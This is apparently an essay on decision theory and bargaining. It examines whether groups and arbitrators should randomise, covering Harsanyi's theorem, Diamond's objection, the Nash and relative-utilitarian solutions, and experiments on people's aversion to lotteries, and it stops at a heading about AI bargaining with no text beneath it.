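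No expected-utility maximiser can have that preference. If V is the group's own utility function, the flip is worth ½V(X) + ½V(Y), which cannot exceed both V(X) and V(Y). The preference violates the independence axiom. Because the group is indifferent between X and Y, the axiom requires it to remain indifferent when each is mixed half and half with X. The first mixture is just X and the second is the coin flip, which the group prefers.

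### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that a society should meet the same standard as a rational person. He assumed that every individual obeys the expected-utility axioms, that society's ranking of lotteries obeys them too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. The last assumption is called Pareto indifference. It follows, in the form that Mongin (1994) gives, that society's utility function is

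V = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

Pareto indifference implies that V depends only on the individuals' utilities. Under expected utility, each individual's utility from a mixture of two lotteries is the average of their utilities from the two, weighted by the mixing probabilities, and the same is true of V. V must therefore be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant.

With equal weights, X, Y and every mixture of them each have a total of 1.2, so the group is indifferent between tossing a coin and choosing either policy outright. With unequal weights, it chooses the policy preferred by the stakeholder with more weight.

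Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with an example that Epstein and Segal (1992) retell in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical citizens, A or B, and is indifferent about which of them gets it. The independence axiom then requires the government to be indifferent between giving the good to A and tossing a coin for it, but many people would prefer the toss because it gives both citizens a chance.

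Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, consider a donated kidney and two patients with equal claims to it. They trace the conflict to State Dominance, the principle that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good however the world turns out. Diamond's objection therefore applies to any theory that keeps this principle, including theories that take inequality into account.

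Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for society should follow, "if anything, higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs. Amartya Sen did not accept that higher standards require obeying the independence axiom. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) supports Sen's view, partly because Harsanyi's assumptions do not allow society to be more risk-averse than its members.

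Epstein and Segal kept expected utility for individuals but replaced it for society with two weaker axioms. The first, mixture symmetry, requires that if society finds two lotteries equally good, a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second must be as good as the reverse. The second requires society to strictly prefer an even mixture of two such lotteries to either one if some individuals prefer the first and some prefer the second. Together with continuity and a strong form of efficiency, these axioms imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of the individuals' utilities.

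The Nash product of two parties has this form, but the product of three does not. For example, agreements with utilities (4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) both have a product of 4. A lottery with a one-third chance of the first agreement and a two-thirds chance of the second has a product of about 5.56, but swapping the chances gives about 5.33. Epstein and Segal's defence of randomising therefore supports the Nash solution only when two parties bargain.

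Wanting fair chances is also different from wanting equal results. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, compare two coin tosses. In the first, two people both get 1 on heads and nothing on tails. In the second, one person gets 1 on heads and the other gets 1 on tails. Many people might prefer the first toss, because both people always get the same result. The Nash product is 0.25 for either toss, since it depends only on each person's own chances. Anyone who defends it as fair has to explain why fairness requires equal chances but not equal results.

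### What should the group do once the coin has landed?

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) imagined a parent with two children and one indivisible treat. The parent does not mind which child gets it but strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. After the toss, the losing child could point this out and ask for another one. If that argument worked, it would work after every toss, and nobody would ever get the treat. The parent refuses because the child has already had a chance.

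The refusal violates consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Critics of non-expected-utility preferences use this principle to argue that people with such preferences will abandon their own plans. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) reports Machina's reply that the principle is essentially the separability these people reject, applied over time, so the critics assume what they need to prove.

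Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain the parent's refusal to toss again by the children's overall chances. If the parent tosses once more when the first child wins, that child's chance of the treat is only a quarter, and the other's is three quarters. In the running example, tossing once more when X comes up gives the stakeholders utilities of 0.4 and 0.8. Their product is 0.32, less than the 0.36 from a single toss.

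The group faces a harder test if the sure compromise Z, worth 0.5 to each stakeholder, is still available after the toss.

| | X | Fair coin | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Sum of utilities | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Suppose the coin has landed on X. A group that now applies the Nash product only to what can still happen will switch to Z, because 0.25 is more than 0.20. If it foresees the switch, it has no reason to toss the coin. Both stakeholders then get 0.5, although each could have had an expected utility of 0.6. A group that maximises the sum of utilities keeps to X. This seems a better argument that the group should obey expected utility than Harsanyi's appeal to higher standards, because the stakeholders lose when the group cannot keep to its plan.

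Such reversals between fair chances and fair results were the most common pattern in a laboratory experiment reported in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018). Bradley and Stefánsson nevertheless think a reasonable person can avoid them. In their example, a decision-maker can give a good to one person, or toss a coin between two others at a small loss to the winner. Once the coin has landed, giving the good to the first person would avoid the loss. They argue that a chance is a benefit in itself, and that going back on the toss would destroy that benefit. Someone who cares about chances therefore still has a reason to honour the result. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) also argues that such behaviour is not irrational if people's attitudes to uncertain prospects are among their ends.

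Bargainers can keep to the plan more easily than a parent can, because they need only a contract that neither side can cancel alone. After the coin lands on X, the first stakeholder would lose half a unit of utility by switching to Z, and so will hold the other to the agreement.

### Putting fairness into the description of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome tried to reconcile tossing a fair coin with the axioms of expected utility. He argued that if a fair procedure matters, it belongs in the description of the outcome. "X after a fair toss" and "X without a toss" are then different outcomes, and the group may prefer the first without violating the independence axiom.

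Suppose each stakeholder gains 0.1 from having had a fair chance, as long as the group honours the result. The toss then has a total value of 1.4, compared with 1.2 for either policy without a toss. Once the coin has landed on X, keeping X is still worth 1.4, while switching to Z is worth 1.0. The group therefore tosses once and stops, considering only the outcomes it can still reach.

But if an outcome can include any feature of the procedure, almost any pattern of choice can be made to fit the axioms. Expected utility theory also requires a ranking of every lottery over the outcomes, including a hard-to-imagine one that gives "X after a fair toss" for certain. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in Broome's reply but consider it an open question whether one can redescribe the outcomes without contradiction.

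It also matters whether fairness counts only because the stakeholders value it. If they do value a fair chance, an arbitrator can measure the 0.1 and include it in their utilities. If fairness matters even when nobody involved cares about it, two options can be equally good for every stakeholder and still differ in fairness. A group that prefers the fairer option then violates Pareto indifference, another of Harsanyi's assumptions.

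Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, had already argued that a utilitarian account of random selection is inadequate. As Lazenby (2014) describes his view, people have claims to a good, and a lottery gives those claims a surrogate satisfaction, which one can weigh against fairness in the outcome. Lazenby objects that the lottery should count only when the outcomes are equally fair. If the two stakeholders have equal claims, Z is fairer than the coin flip on Lazenby's ordering, however good the odds, whereas Broome's weighing could favour either.

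### A bargaining rule that gains nothing from lotteries

In *Rational Bargaining*, Philipp Peitler accepts Harsanyi's standard and asks which bargaining solution meets it. The paper expresses the standard in two axioms for rules that can return several agreements. The first axiom, called "no benefit of randomisation", requires that any agreement the rule chooses without lotteries is still chosen when lotteries become available, though lotteries may be chosen alongside it. The second requires that if the rule chooses two agreements when lotteries are available, it also chooses every mixture of them.

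Policies X and Y are enough to show that the usual solutions violate the first axiom. Without lotteries, the Nash solution returns both X and Y, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution returns (0.2, 0.2), but with lotteries each returns only the coin flip. Peitler gives the same proof with any number between 0 and 1 in place of 0.2.

Peitler adds four more familiar axioms: efficiency, invariance to the units of utility, symmetry of the set of choices when the problem is symmetric, and a weak form of contraction independence. The last applies only when removing options leaves each party's best hope unchanged, and both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions satisfy it. Only relative utilitarianism satisfies all six axioms. With the utility of D set to 0, it chooses the agreements that maximise

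u₁/m₁ + u₂/m₂,

where mᵢ is the highest utility that party i could get.

The proof for two parties starts with a set whose only efficient points are (1, x) and (x, 1). By symmetry, the rule must choose both. When lotteries become available, the first axiom keeps both points among the choices, and the second adds every point on the line between them, where utilities sum to 1 + x. Any other problem can be rescaled so that each party's highest possible utility is 1. We can then pick x so that 1 + x is the highest total in the rescaled problem, which therefore fits inside the region below the line and touches the line. By weak contraction independence, the rule chooses exactly the problem's points on the line, which are the points with the highest total.

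In the tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, relative utilitarianism maximises (1 − t) + √t and sets the tariff t at 1/4. The Nash solution sets it at 1/3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution at about 0.38. For X and Y, relative utilitarianism allows either policy and any lottery between them, but excludes Z.

Peitler also designed a game for an arbitrator who does not know the parties' utilities. Each party proposes an agreement and states a probability for each party, as a claim about how good the agreement is for that party. If the proposals match, the arbitrator carries them out. If there are two different proposals, the one with the higher total claim goes to a vote, and those who proposed the other one vote first. Anyone who rejects it chooses an agreement, which takes effect with the probability claimed for them. Otherwise D results.

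Suppose the first stakeholder proposes X with honest claims of 1 and 0.2, and the second proposes Z with inflated claims of 0.7 each. The first stakeholder votes first and rejects Z, because a 70 per cent chance of X is worth 0.7 to them and Z is worth only 0.5. The second then gets an expected utility of at most 0.14, which is less than the 0.2 from agreeing to X, so they have no reason to inflate the claims.

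### Secret coins and costly coins

Peitler suspects that people like the coin flip for reasons that bargaining theory should set aside. They may care how the arbitrator decides, so that losing a public toss feels better than being passed over. They may see a toss as the obvious way to break a tie, or want to stop a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. An arbitrator who maximises expected utility can accept all three reasons and may strictly prefer a public toss to a direct decision, but cannot strictly prefer a secret toss, which changes only the probabilities.

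To remove these reasons, Peitler imagines two people who care only about who gets an indivisible item, and an unbiased arbitrator who doesn't know which person is which. The arbitrator can give the item directly to one of them, or use a random device that destroys it with probability c and otherwise gives each person an even chance of it. The Nash product is 0 if the arbitrator gives the item directly and (1 − c)²/4 if the arbitrator uses the device. The Nash solution is therefore to use the device even if c is 99 per cent, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same. Under relative utilitarianism, the arbitrator gives the item directly whenever c is above 0.

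The example is extreme because the loser of a direct allocation gets no more than D. With X and Y, a device that leads to D with probability c gives each stakeholder 0.6(1 − c). The Nash product is higher for the device than for either policy only if c is below about 25 per cent. Accepting a risk of D close to that limit is still a large sacrifice if an arbitrator can impose a decision. But someone who is offered nothing better than D has no reason to sign, and if both parties can refuse, a lottery that risks D may be the only agreement they will accept. Peitler's example is therefore a stronger objection to Nash's theory as advice to an arbitrator than as a prediction of what bargainers will do.

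### How little can one party get?

Relative utilitarianism has the opposite problem. When two risk-neutral people divide a dollar, every efficient division gives the same total utility, so the rule permits giving the whole dollar to either person. Peitler's game excludes such agreements because it produces only agreements that make every party better off than D.

Relative utilitarianism can also leave a party with almost nothing when it has a unique answer. Suppose the possible agreements are worth (1, 0.01), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) to the two parties. The totals are 1.01, 1 and 1, so relative utilitarianism chooses the first, and the second party gets 1 per cent of its maximum utility. Allowing lotteries does not help, because any mixture with the other agreements has a lower total. The Nash solution, with lotteries, gives each party about 0.5.

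Peitler argues in defence that fairness requires equal consideration of the parties, not equal expected results, and cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5 per cent of cases. The comparison seems weak, though, because one side in a legal dispute may have the better case, whereas in Nash's bargaining problem neither party has a prior right to the gains.

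The rule also treats strong and weak interests alike. If one person would pay $100 for an item and another would pay $50, the rule gives their claims equal weight because it counts the item as 1 for each. Peitler shows that if the scale of utility does reflect the strength of interests, dropping invariance to units and requiring full contraction independence leads to the ordinary sum of utilities, which awards the item to the first person.

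### Keeping to a plan

Scott Garrabrant, in a series of posts on geometric rationality from 2022, defends groups that randomise and rejects the independence axiom for them. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* later rebuilt the theory from smaller parts. A geometrically rational group first takes each member's expected utility and then ranks lotteries by the weighted geometric mean of the results. For two members with weights q and 1 − q, the group maximises

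(expected u₁)^q · (expected u₂)^(1 − q).

With equal weights this is the square root of the Nash product, so the coin flip scores 0.6 and X scores about 0.45.

Garrabrant's main example is a couple, Alice and Bob, who must decide where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which he would like even more, and they agree to move there if he gets it. Since Bob already does so well in most cases, they decide on Atlanta if he doesn't get the offer.

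For example, suppose Atlanta is worth 0.6 to Alice and 0.1 to Bob, Boston 0.2 and 0.5, and California 0.2 and 1. With equal weights, the product of their utilities is 0.10 for Boston and 0.06 for Atlanta, so the couple prefers Boston. Now suppose they have an 80 per cent chance of California, with Boston or Atlanta as the fallback. The plan with Boston gives expected utilities of 0.2 and 0.9, a product of 0.18. The plan with Atlanta gives 0.28 and 0.82, a product of about 0.23. Adding the same chance of California to both options therefore reverses the couple's preference.

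If the offer doesn't come, a critic might expect them to pay to exchange Atlanta for Boston. Garrabrant replies that they will decline, because they still take account of the possibility that Bob got the job. Like Machina's parent, they judge the plan as a whole. Bob now bears a loss for a benefit that never arrived, so the plan works only if he accepts that reasoning or committed himself in advance. Garrabrant also assumes that they cannot compensate each other efficiently. If Bob could pay Alice at a fixed rate of exchange, they would do better to maximise the sum of their utilities and settle the difference with a payment.

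Parties who don't trust the group to remember its plan can draw lots once to decide whose utility function the group will maximise. Each party has a fair chance in the draw, and afterwards the group maximises expected utility, so it has no reason to draw again. But this gives up compromises such as Z whenever the winner prefers something else.

### Lotteries that no majority would replace

Random choice can also be based on majority voting. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a rule for combining individual rankings must make one person a dictator if it always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares two options only by how individuals rank those two. Relative utilitarianism fails the last condition. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example in which one person assigns three options utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and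 another assigns them ⅓, 1 and 0. The first option has the highest total. If the first person's utility for the second option rises to ½, the second option wins, although neither person has changed their ranking of the two.

Brandl and Brandt let options include lotteries and drop two requirements, transitivity and the independence axiom. Arrow's other conditions, with equal treatment of individuals, then allow exactly one rule. The rule compares two lotteries by drawing an option from each and picking a person at random. The group prefers the first lottery if that person is more likely to prefer the first lottery's option than the second's. A lottery that no other lottery beats is called a maximal lottery, and at least one always exists.

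Their example has 100 delegates and four budget proposals. Proposal A beats B by 70 votes to 30, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45, so whichever of the three is chosen, a majority prefers another. The maximal lottery gives A and B a probability of one sixth each and C a probability of two thirds. Withdrawing the fourth proposal, which loses to both A and C, does not change this lottery. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) also recommends random choice for such cycles, using a different model in which the planner's choices are random.

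This case for randomising differs from Diamond's. The maximal lottery only ties with each of A, B and C, so the group never strictly prefers it to all the proposals it mixes. When one stakeholder prefers policy X and the other prefers Y, every lottery ties with every other, and the rule gives no reason to toss a coin. Adding Z changes nothing, because the rule counts who prefers what and ignores how strongly they prefer it.

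After the draw, the majority cycle returns. If C wins, 55 of the 100 delegates would rather have B. The delegates therefore need to commit to the result, unless they can carry out the mixture itself. They can do this with a budget by averaging the proposals, weighted by their probabilities in the draw, which allocates 25 per cent to education and 30 per cent to health.

### When the parties themselves depart from expected utility

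Harsanyi and Peitler assume that the individuals obey the axioms. If the individuals do not, a group can strictly prefer a coin flip while still adding up its members' utilities. Bradley and Stefánsson consider people who value a 50% chance of a kidney at more than half the value of the kidney. If a 50% chance of the better policy has a weight of 0.6, the flip between X and Y is worth 0.68 to each stakeholder, and the total of 1.36 exceeds the 1.2 from either policy.

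Pessimism has the opposite effect. With w(p) = p², the flip is worth 0.4 to each person, for a total of only 0.8. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rank-dependent utility can support Diamond's judgement only with special assumptions about how the planner's attitudes relate to those of the people affected. They favour a theory in which chances are valuable in themselves, with diminishing marginal value, so moving from no chance to a half chance matters more than moving from a half chance to certainty.

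Pessimism also undermines Peitler's treatment of lotteries. The first axiom assumes that allowing lotteries fills in the feasible set with straight lines, which is correct only for expected-utility maximisers. Breaking ties by a coin toss also causes the same problem here as it did for the Nash product. Relative utilitarianism still ranks X and Y equally and excludes Z, although both pessimists prefer Z to a coin toss between X and Y.

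## Do people dislike having their fate decided by a lottery?

A stakeholder who turns down a coin toss between policies X and Y may object to the toss itself. In 2009, French-speaking Belgium tried allocating places in oversubscribed high schools at random. *Rituals of Reason* (Bouacida and Foucart, 2022) reports that some parents and the media called the scheme the "lottery law", and that a set of criteria replaced it after only a year.

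### Four complaints that sound alike

People who say they don't want a lottery may mean different things. Some dislike the spread of outcomes, because losing would hurt them more than winning would help. Others give the better outcome less weight than its probability. Some dislike the procedure of drawing lots, whatever the odds. Others accept the draw but resent the result once they have lost.

Each complaint could lead a stakeholder to prefer the sure compromise Z to the coin flip, so that preference doesn't show which complaint the stakeholder has. The choices in the table are more informative. In the first two rows, z is the amount of money whose utility is halfway between the utilities of 0 and 100.

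| Complaint | Choice | Revealing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of outcomes | Which amount is z? | Less than 50 |
| Distorted probabilities | A half chance of z, or a quarter chance of 100 | The half chance of z |
| The procedure | A coin toss, or an equally unpredictable contest for the same prize | The contest |
| Resentment after losing | Once an agreed toss has selected Y, keep Y or take D | D, from someone who would prefer Y to D without a toss |

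An arbitrator can find z by Wakker's method, which compares only even-chance lotteries, so a dislike of drawing lots affects both options equally and cancels out. It also cancels out in the second row, where both options are lotteries. If 100 has a utility of 1, an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between a half chance of z and a quarter chance of 100, while someone with w(p) = p² values the first at 0.125 and the second at about 0.06. In the last row, the toss is already over, so disliking the procedure gives no reason to choose D.

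People may also suspect that a draw is rigged. *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025) mentions that random allocation of affordable housing sometimes leads to calls for waiting lists, because people fear corruption or a faked draw. These people doubt the stated probabilities, and a draw that everyone can check might remove that doubt.

### Coin tosses in grave decisions

Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, asked students in the Netherlands about two people who both need the only free place in intensive care after a car accident. The man, aged 32, caused the accident, while the woman, aged 69, has fewer years left to live. Of the students who judged the arguments for saving each person, 59 per cent found them equally strong, but only 17 per cent of those who had to choose whom to save would toss a coin. For two patients who needed the same kidney, the figures were 53 and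 26 per cent.

When less was at stake, the gap was small between the share of students who found the arguments equally strong and the share who would toss a coin. The shares were 42 and 30 per cent when two authors disagreed about whose name should come first on an article, and 42 and 52 per cent when two friends were choosing between a play and a concert. Neither difference was statistically significant.

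The wording of the random option also affected how many students chose it. In a later version of the accident scenario, 30 per cent chose to toss a coin, 67 per cent chose to "use a random device", and 78 per cent chose to give both victims an equal chance. A coin toss fits all three descriptions, so a theory in which people care only about outcomes and their probabilities can't explain the difference. The students did not seem to doubt that coins are fair, since another group, when ranking four random methods by fairness, most often put the coin first.

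Two of the experiments suggest that bargainers may object less than these students did, because bargainers start from a conflict and each has a stake in the result. When the scenario emphasised that the two doctors were firmly opposed, support for a coin toss rose from 23 to 48 per cent. In the kidney scenario, the acceptability of a coin toss rose from 3.7 to 5.5 on a ten-point scale when the doctor was related to one of the patients.

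However, the students decided hypothetical cases about other people. Keren and Teigen suggest that a coin toss may conflict with the idea that decision-makers should give reasons and take responsibility. Someone who agrees to toss a coin for their own share has less to justify to others.

### Votes over real prizes

Bouacida and Foucart tested whether people dislike lotteries when their own money is at stake. In their first experiment, 1,324 online workers voted on how to choose the half of their group that would receive an extra $1.60. One option was always a bet on a state lottery. The alternative was a rock-paper-scissors tournament, a contest to guess which paintings one of the experimenters preferred, or an opaque algorithm that ranked people by a time of day. Half the group won under every procedure, and participants' beliefs about how they would do were not correlated with how they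 did.

The tournament and the painting contest together received 61 per cent of the votes against the lottery, but the algorithm received 43 per cent. Expected odds do not explain the result, because participants were about as likely to expect to do better in the lottery as in the alternative. Among those who expected to win the lottery but not the tournament, 46 per cent still voted for the tournament.

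The tournament remained just as popular when the experimenters announced that its bottom half would get the money, so its appeal may not be that it seems to reward merit. Bouacida and Foucart suggest that people may value the ritual of playing, although they can't rule out that participants overlooked the unusual rule. Control also mattered, as letting people choose their own lottery bets raised the lottery's share of the vote from 39 to 50 per cent.

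In a second experiment, with 577 participants in the United States, Bouacida and Foucart found that 78 per cent preferred rock-paper-scissors to the lottery and 56 per cent preferred the arbitrary algorithm. Most participants in the first experiment had preferred the lottery to the algorithm, so it remains unclear whether people dislike lotteries as such. The evidence that they prefer a contest is stronger. The published version, Bouacida and Foucart (2025), also reports that the aversion to lotteries is particularly strong when the alternative resembles a procedure based on merit.

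The second experiment also asked participants for the smallest payment that would make them switch procedures. The average was between $1.32 and $1.41, when the prize was $2. These amounts are hard to interpret as the value of getting one's preferred procedure, since a 50% chance of $2 is worth only $1 on average. People who had chosen the lottery demanded about as much as those who had rejected it, so some people seem to like lotteries as strongly as others dislike them.

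### Objections to randomised experiments

A randomised experiment assigns each person one of two policies by chance. In a summary quoted in *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, Meyer and colleagues (2019) report 16 studies with 5,873 participants. People often approved of giving everyone policy A or giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of an experiment to find out which was better.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that this pattern can arise even if nobody minds randomisation. Suppose that 30 per cent of people can't eat dairy and another 30 per cent can't eat peanuts. An experiment that randomly serves either a dairy dessert or a peanut dessert is unacceptable to 60 per cent, although each dessert is unacceptable to only 30 per cent. The right comparison is therefore between the experiment and the policy that each person likes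 less.

Each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate the ratings of the less-liked policy. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for the less-liked policy. The same three researchers ran six studies of corporate experiments, reported in *Critical condition* (2020), and found that people accepted an experiment whenever they accepted all the policies in it.

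Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. In four of the five scenarios, participants on average rated the experiment lower than whichever policy they individually liked less. Across all five, 37 per cent of participants rated the experiment below both policies, and 24 per cent objected to the experiment without objecting to either policy.

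If these ratings measured how people value lotteries over their own outcomes, they would conflict with every model of pessimism discussed so far. Under rank-dependent utility and Gul's model, a coin toss between two definite policies is never worth less than the worse policy, whereas a dislike of the procedure itself could make the coin toss worth less.

But the participants rated how appropriate someone else's decision was, and an experiment involves more than a random draw. In one scenario, patients at a walk-in clinic see whichever doctor is free, so chance determines which drug they get even without an experiment. Many participants still objected to the experiment. They may dislike the idea of experimenting on patients more than they dislike chance.

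Across the five scenarios, 44 per cent of participants ranked the experiment as the worst option and 37 per cent ranked it as the best. Researchers disagree about how general the aversion to experiments is. Mazar and colleagues reproduced the effect in a direct replication but not consistently in six modified versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) argue in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the modified versions changed too many details at once to show why the results varied.

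### When people accept lots

Acceptance of a lottery depends heavily on the alternative. In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 vaccines for 1,000 nurses. Half rated a lottery and half rated a committee of independent physicians. Average agreement was 37 out of 100 for the lottery and 61 for the committee. Agreement with the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India.

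This comparison does not isolate a dislike of drawing lots, because the committee, unlike the lottery, would choose the nurses it believed would benefit most. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) describes the same tension in public services, where lotteries are arguably a fairer procedure but may be unacceptable if some people have much greater needs. In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) found that surveyed parents rated algorithms as fairer than traditional ways of allocating school resources, which included lotteries.

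Many people will use a lottery when they can choose case by case. In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, participants could choose which of two patients should get a ventilator or leave the choice to chance. They left it to chance for only 20 per cent of the pairs, but 62 per cent of them did so at least once. *Fairness preferences over allocation of scarce medical resources* (2025) reports strong support among 301 respondents for lotteries with unequal chances. Only 17 per cent favoured equal probabilities, while 63 per cent favoured younger patients and 20 per cent older ones.

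Research funders increasingly use partial lotteries, in which reviewers' assessments determine each applicant's chance of selection. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) lists funders in several countries that award grants this way, including New Zealand's Health Research Council and the Swiss National Science Foundation.

Bouacida and Foucart also cite experiments by Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) as evidence that people see lotteries as fair and accept unequal results more readily when a lottery produces them. Citing work by Agranov and Ortoleva, they add that people often randomise when they are indifferent or undecided between two options. But randomising one's own choice is different from letting a lottery decide who gets a prize.

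### Resentment after the draw

People may agree to a draw and object only when they lose. In *Acceptability of a feasibility randomized clinical trial of a microenterprise intervention*, all 43 participants agreed to random assignment. Afterwards, four members of the comparison group (21 per cent) said they disliked it because it had kept them out of the programme they wanted. The sample is tiny, but *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes similar resentment in trials in Kenya and South Africa, where some people who received no money thought the random division was unfair.

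We can't attribute this resentment to the lottery without knowing how people react when they lose for another reason. Thomas and colleagues report a study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues of people who were passed over for a vaccine and offered it later. These people were 22 per cent more likely to refuse the later offer if they had lost a lottery than if they knew of no particular method for deciding who went first. They were even more likely to refuse if the vaccine had gone first to priority groups, such as high-risk people in group housing. Losing to a priority rule may therefore cause more resentment than losing a lottery.

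### A cost for drawing lots

We can model a dislike of the procedure by subtracting a cost c from each stakeholder's expected utility whenever a lottery takes place. If X has probability p and Y has probability 1 − p, the utilities are

u₁ = 0.2 + 0.8p − c and u₂ = 0.2 + 0.8(1 − p) − c, for 0 < p < 1.

There is no cost when p is 0 or 1, because nobody draws lots. The fair coin is worth 0.6 − c to each stakeholder. Both prefer Z once c exceeds 0.1, and the coin's Nash product falls below that of X or Y once

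(0.6 − c)² < 0.2, or c > 0.6 − √0.2 ≈ 0.153.

Suppose that c is 0.16. The coin is then worth 0.44 to each stakeholder, and the product of their utilities is 0.194. As p approaches 1, the utilities approach (0.84, 0.04), but at p = 1 they jump to (1, 0.2). The same jump occurs at Y. The feasible set therefore consists of two isolated points and a line segment below them, along with D and lotteries that include it. Both stakeholders would rather have X outright than a coin with more than an 80 per cent chance of X.

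If we treat "X by lot" and "X outright" as different outcomes, as Broome would, these stakeholders still obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The feasible set has gaps because nobody can hold a lottery between X outright and Y outright, which would help fill them. The draw itself turns the outcomes into X by lot and Y by lot. Under pessimism, by contrast, the lottery is available but the stakeholders value it less.

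The dislike of lotteries, c, also distorts the answers to Nash's question. A stakeholder with c = 0.16 and a utility of 0.2 for Y would need a 36 per cent chance of X, with D otherwise, to give up Y. The answer for Z is 66 per cent. As with pessimists, an arbitrator who averages the answers for X and Y overvalues a coin flip between them at 68 per cent and wrongly chooses it over Z. The arbitrator can avoid this error by asking what chance of X is as good as a half chance of Y. Both options are then lotteries, so c cancels and the answer is 10 per cent, which doubles to the correct utility of 0.2.

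People can differ in how much they dislike a draw, and someone who values a fair draw can even gain utility from one. Suppose any draw lowers the first stakeholder's utility by 0.16 and raises the second's by 0.1. The Nash solution is then a lottery with a 66 per cent chance of X, which gives each a utility of 0.57. The first stakeholder gets better odds as compensation for accepting a draw, and so has a reason to exaggerate the dislike.

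Only the loser of a draw feels resentment, so it requires a different formula. If losing lowers the loser's utility by r, the fair coin is worth 0.6 − r/2 to each stakeholder, and its Nash product falls below 0.2 only when r exceeds about 0.31. But if walking away ends the resentment, the loser would rather have D than the other's policy once r exceeds 0.2. Without Z, the stakeholders could therefore agree to a coin toss that the loser will want to abandon.

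### How does a cost differ from pessimism?

A single choice cannot always distinguish a dislike of the procedure from a distorted view of probabilities. A fixed cost of 0.16 and a weight of 0.3 for a half chance both make the fair coin worth 0.44. If the cost can vary with p, the two models can agree about every lottery between X and Y. For example, the pessimists with w(p) = p² behave exactly like expected-utility maximisers who pay a cost of

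c(p) = 0.8p(1 − p).

This cost is highest for a fair coin and disappears gradually as either policy becomes certain, so it produces a curve without jumps.

The models make different predictions when the procedure changes but the odds do not. A weighting function applies to probabilities whatever produces them, so a pessimist is no better off when a contest with the same odds replaces a coin toss. Someone who dislikes only explicit draws is better off with the contest. They are also unharmed by a secret toss of the kind Peitler discusses, at least until they find out about it. The votes between equally unpredictable procedures that Bouacida and Foucart report are therefore better evidence that people dislike the procedure itself than any refusal of a coin toss in favour of something certain.

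We can also use small chances to distinguish a fixed cost from pessimism. Suppose the first stakeholder can have Y outright or a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of X and a 90 per cent chance of Y. A pessimist accepts the lottery or is indifferent, because its worst outcome is Y. A stakeholder with a fixed cost of 0.16 values the lottery at only 0.12, and so takes Y.

A fixed dislike of lotteries should matter least when the stakes are high, whereas the effect of probability weighting grows in proportion to the difference between the outcomes. Keren and Teigen found the strongest objections to lotteries in matters of life and death. If people deciding their own fate react the same way, their dislike must also grow with the stakes, and an estimate from a $2 prize will understate it in a serious negotiation.

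### Can a richer description excuse any choice?

Counting "X by lot" as a separate outcome is open to the same objection as Broome's defence of fair chances. Suppose someone chooses X over the coin flip, the flip over Z, and Z over X. These choices form a cycle, but they fit expected utility if "X when Z was available" is a different outcome from "X when the flip was available". A theory that permits this makes no predictions, so an arbitrator cannot use it to infer from one choice what a stakeholder will want in another.

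The procedural-cost model avoids this problem only if it limits what the cost can depend on. It could, for example, assume that every public draw with known odds has the same cost for a given person. If a stakeholder finds the fair coin as good as a sure policy worth 0.44, the cost must be 0.16. The model then makes two falsifiable predictions, that this stakeholder will turn down the 10 per cent chance of X and take Y, and that they will give up as much as 0.16 to replace the coin with an equally unpredictable contest.

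Keren and Teigen's results count against such a strict rule, because support more than doubled when "a random device" replaced the coin. We could fit this result by treating a coin toss and the use of a random device as different outcomes, even though the two phrases can describe the same event with the same consequences for everyone. An arbitrator has good reason to respect a dislike that persists once people understand what the draw involves, but only a weak reason to give up an agreement that would benefit both sides because of a dislike that disappears when someone rewords the proposal.

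## What follows for bargaining over the behaviour of AI systems?

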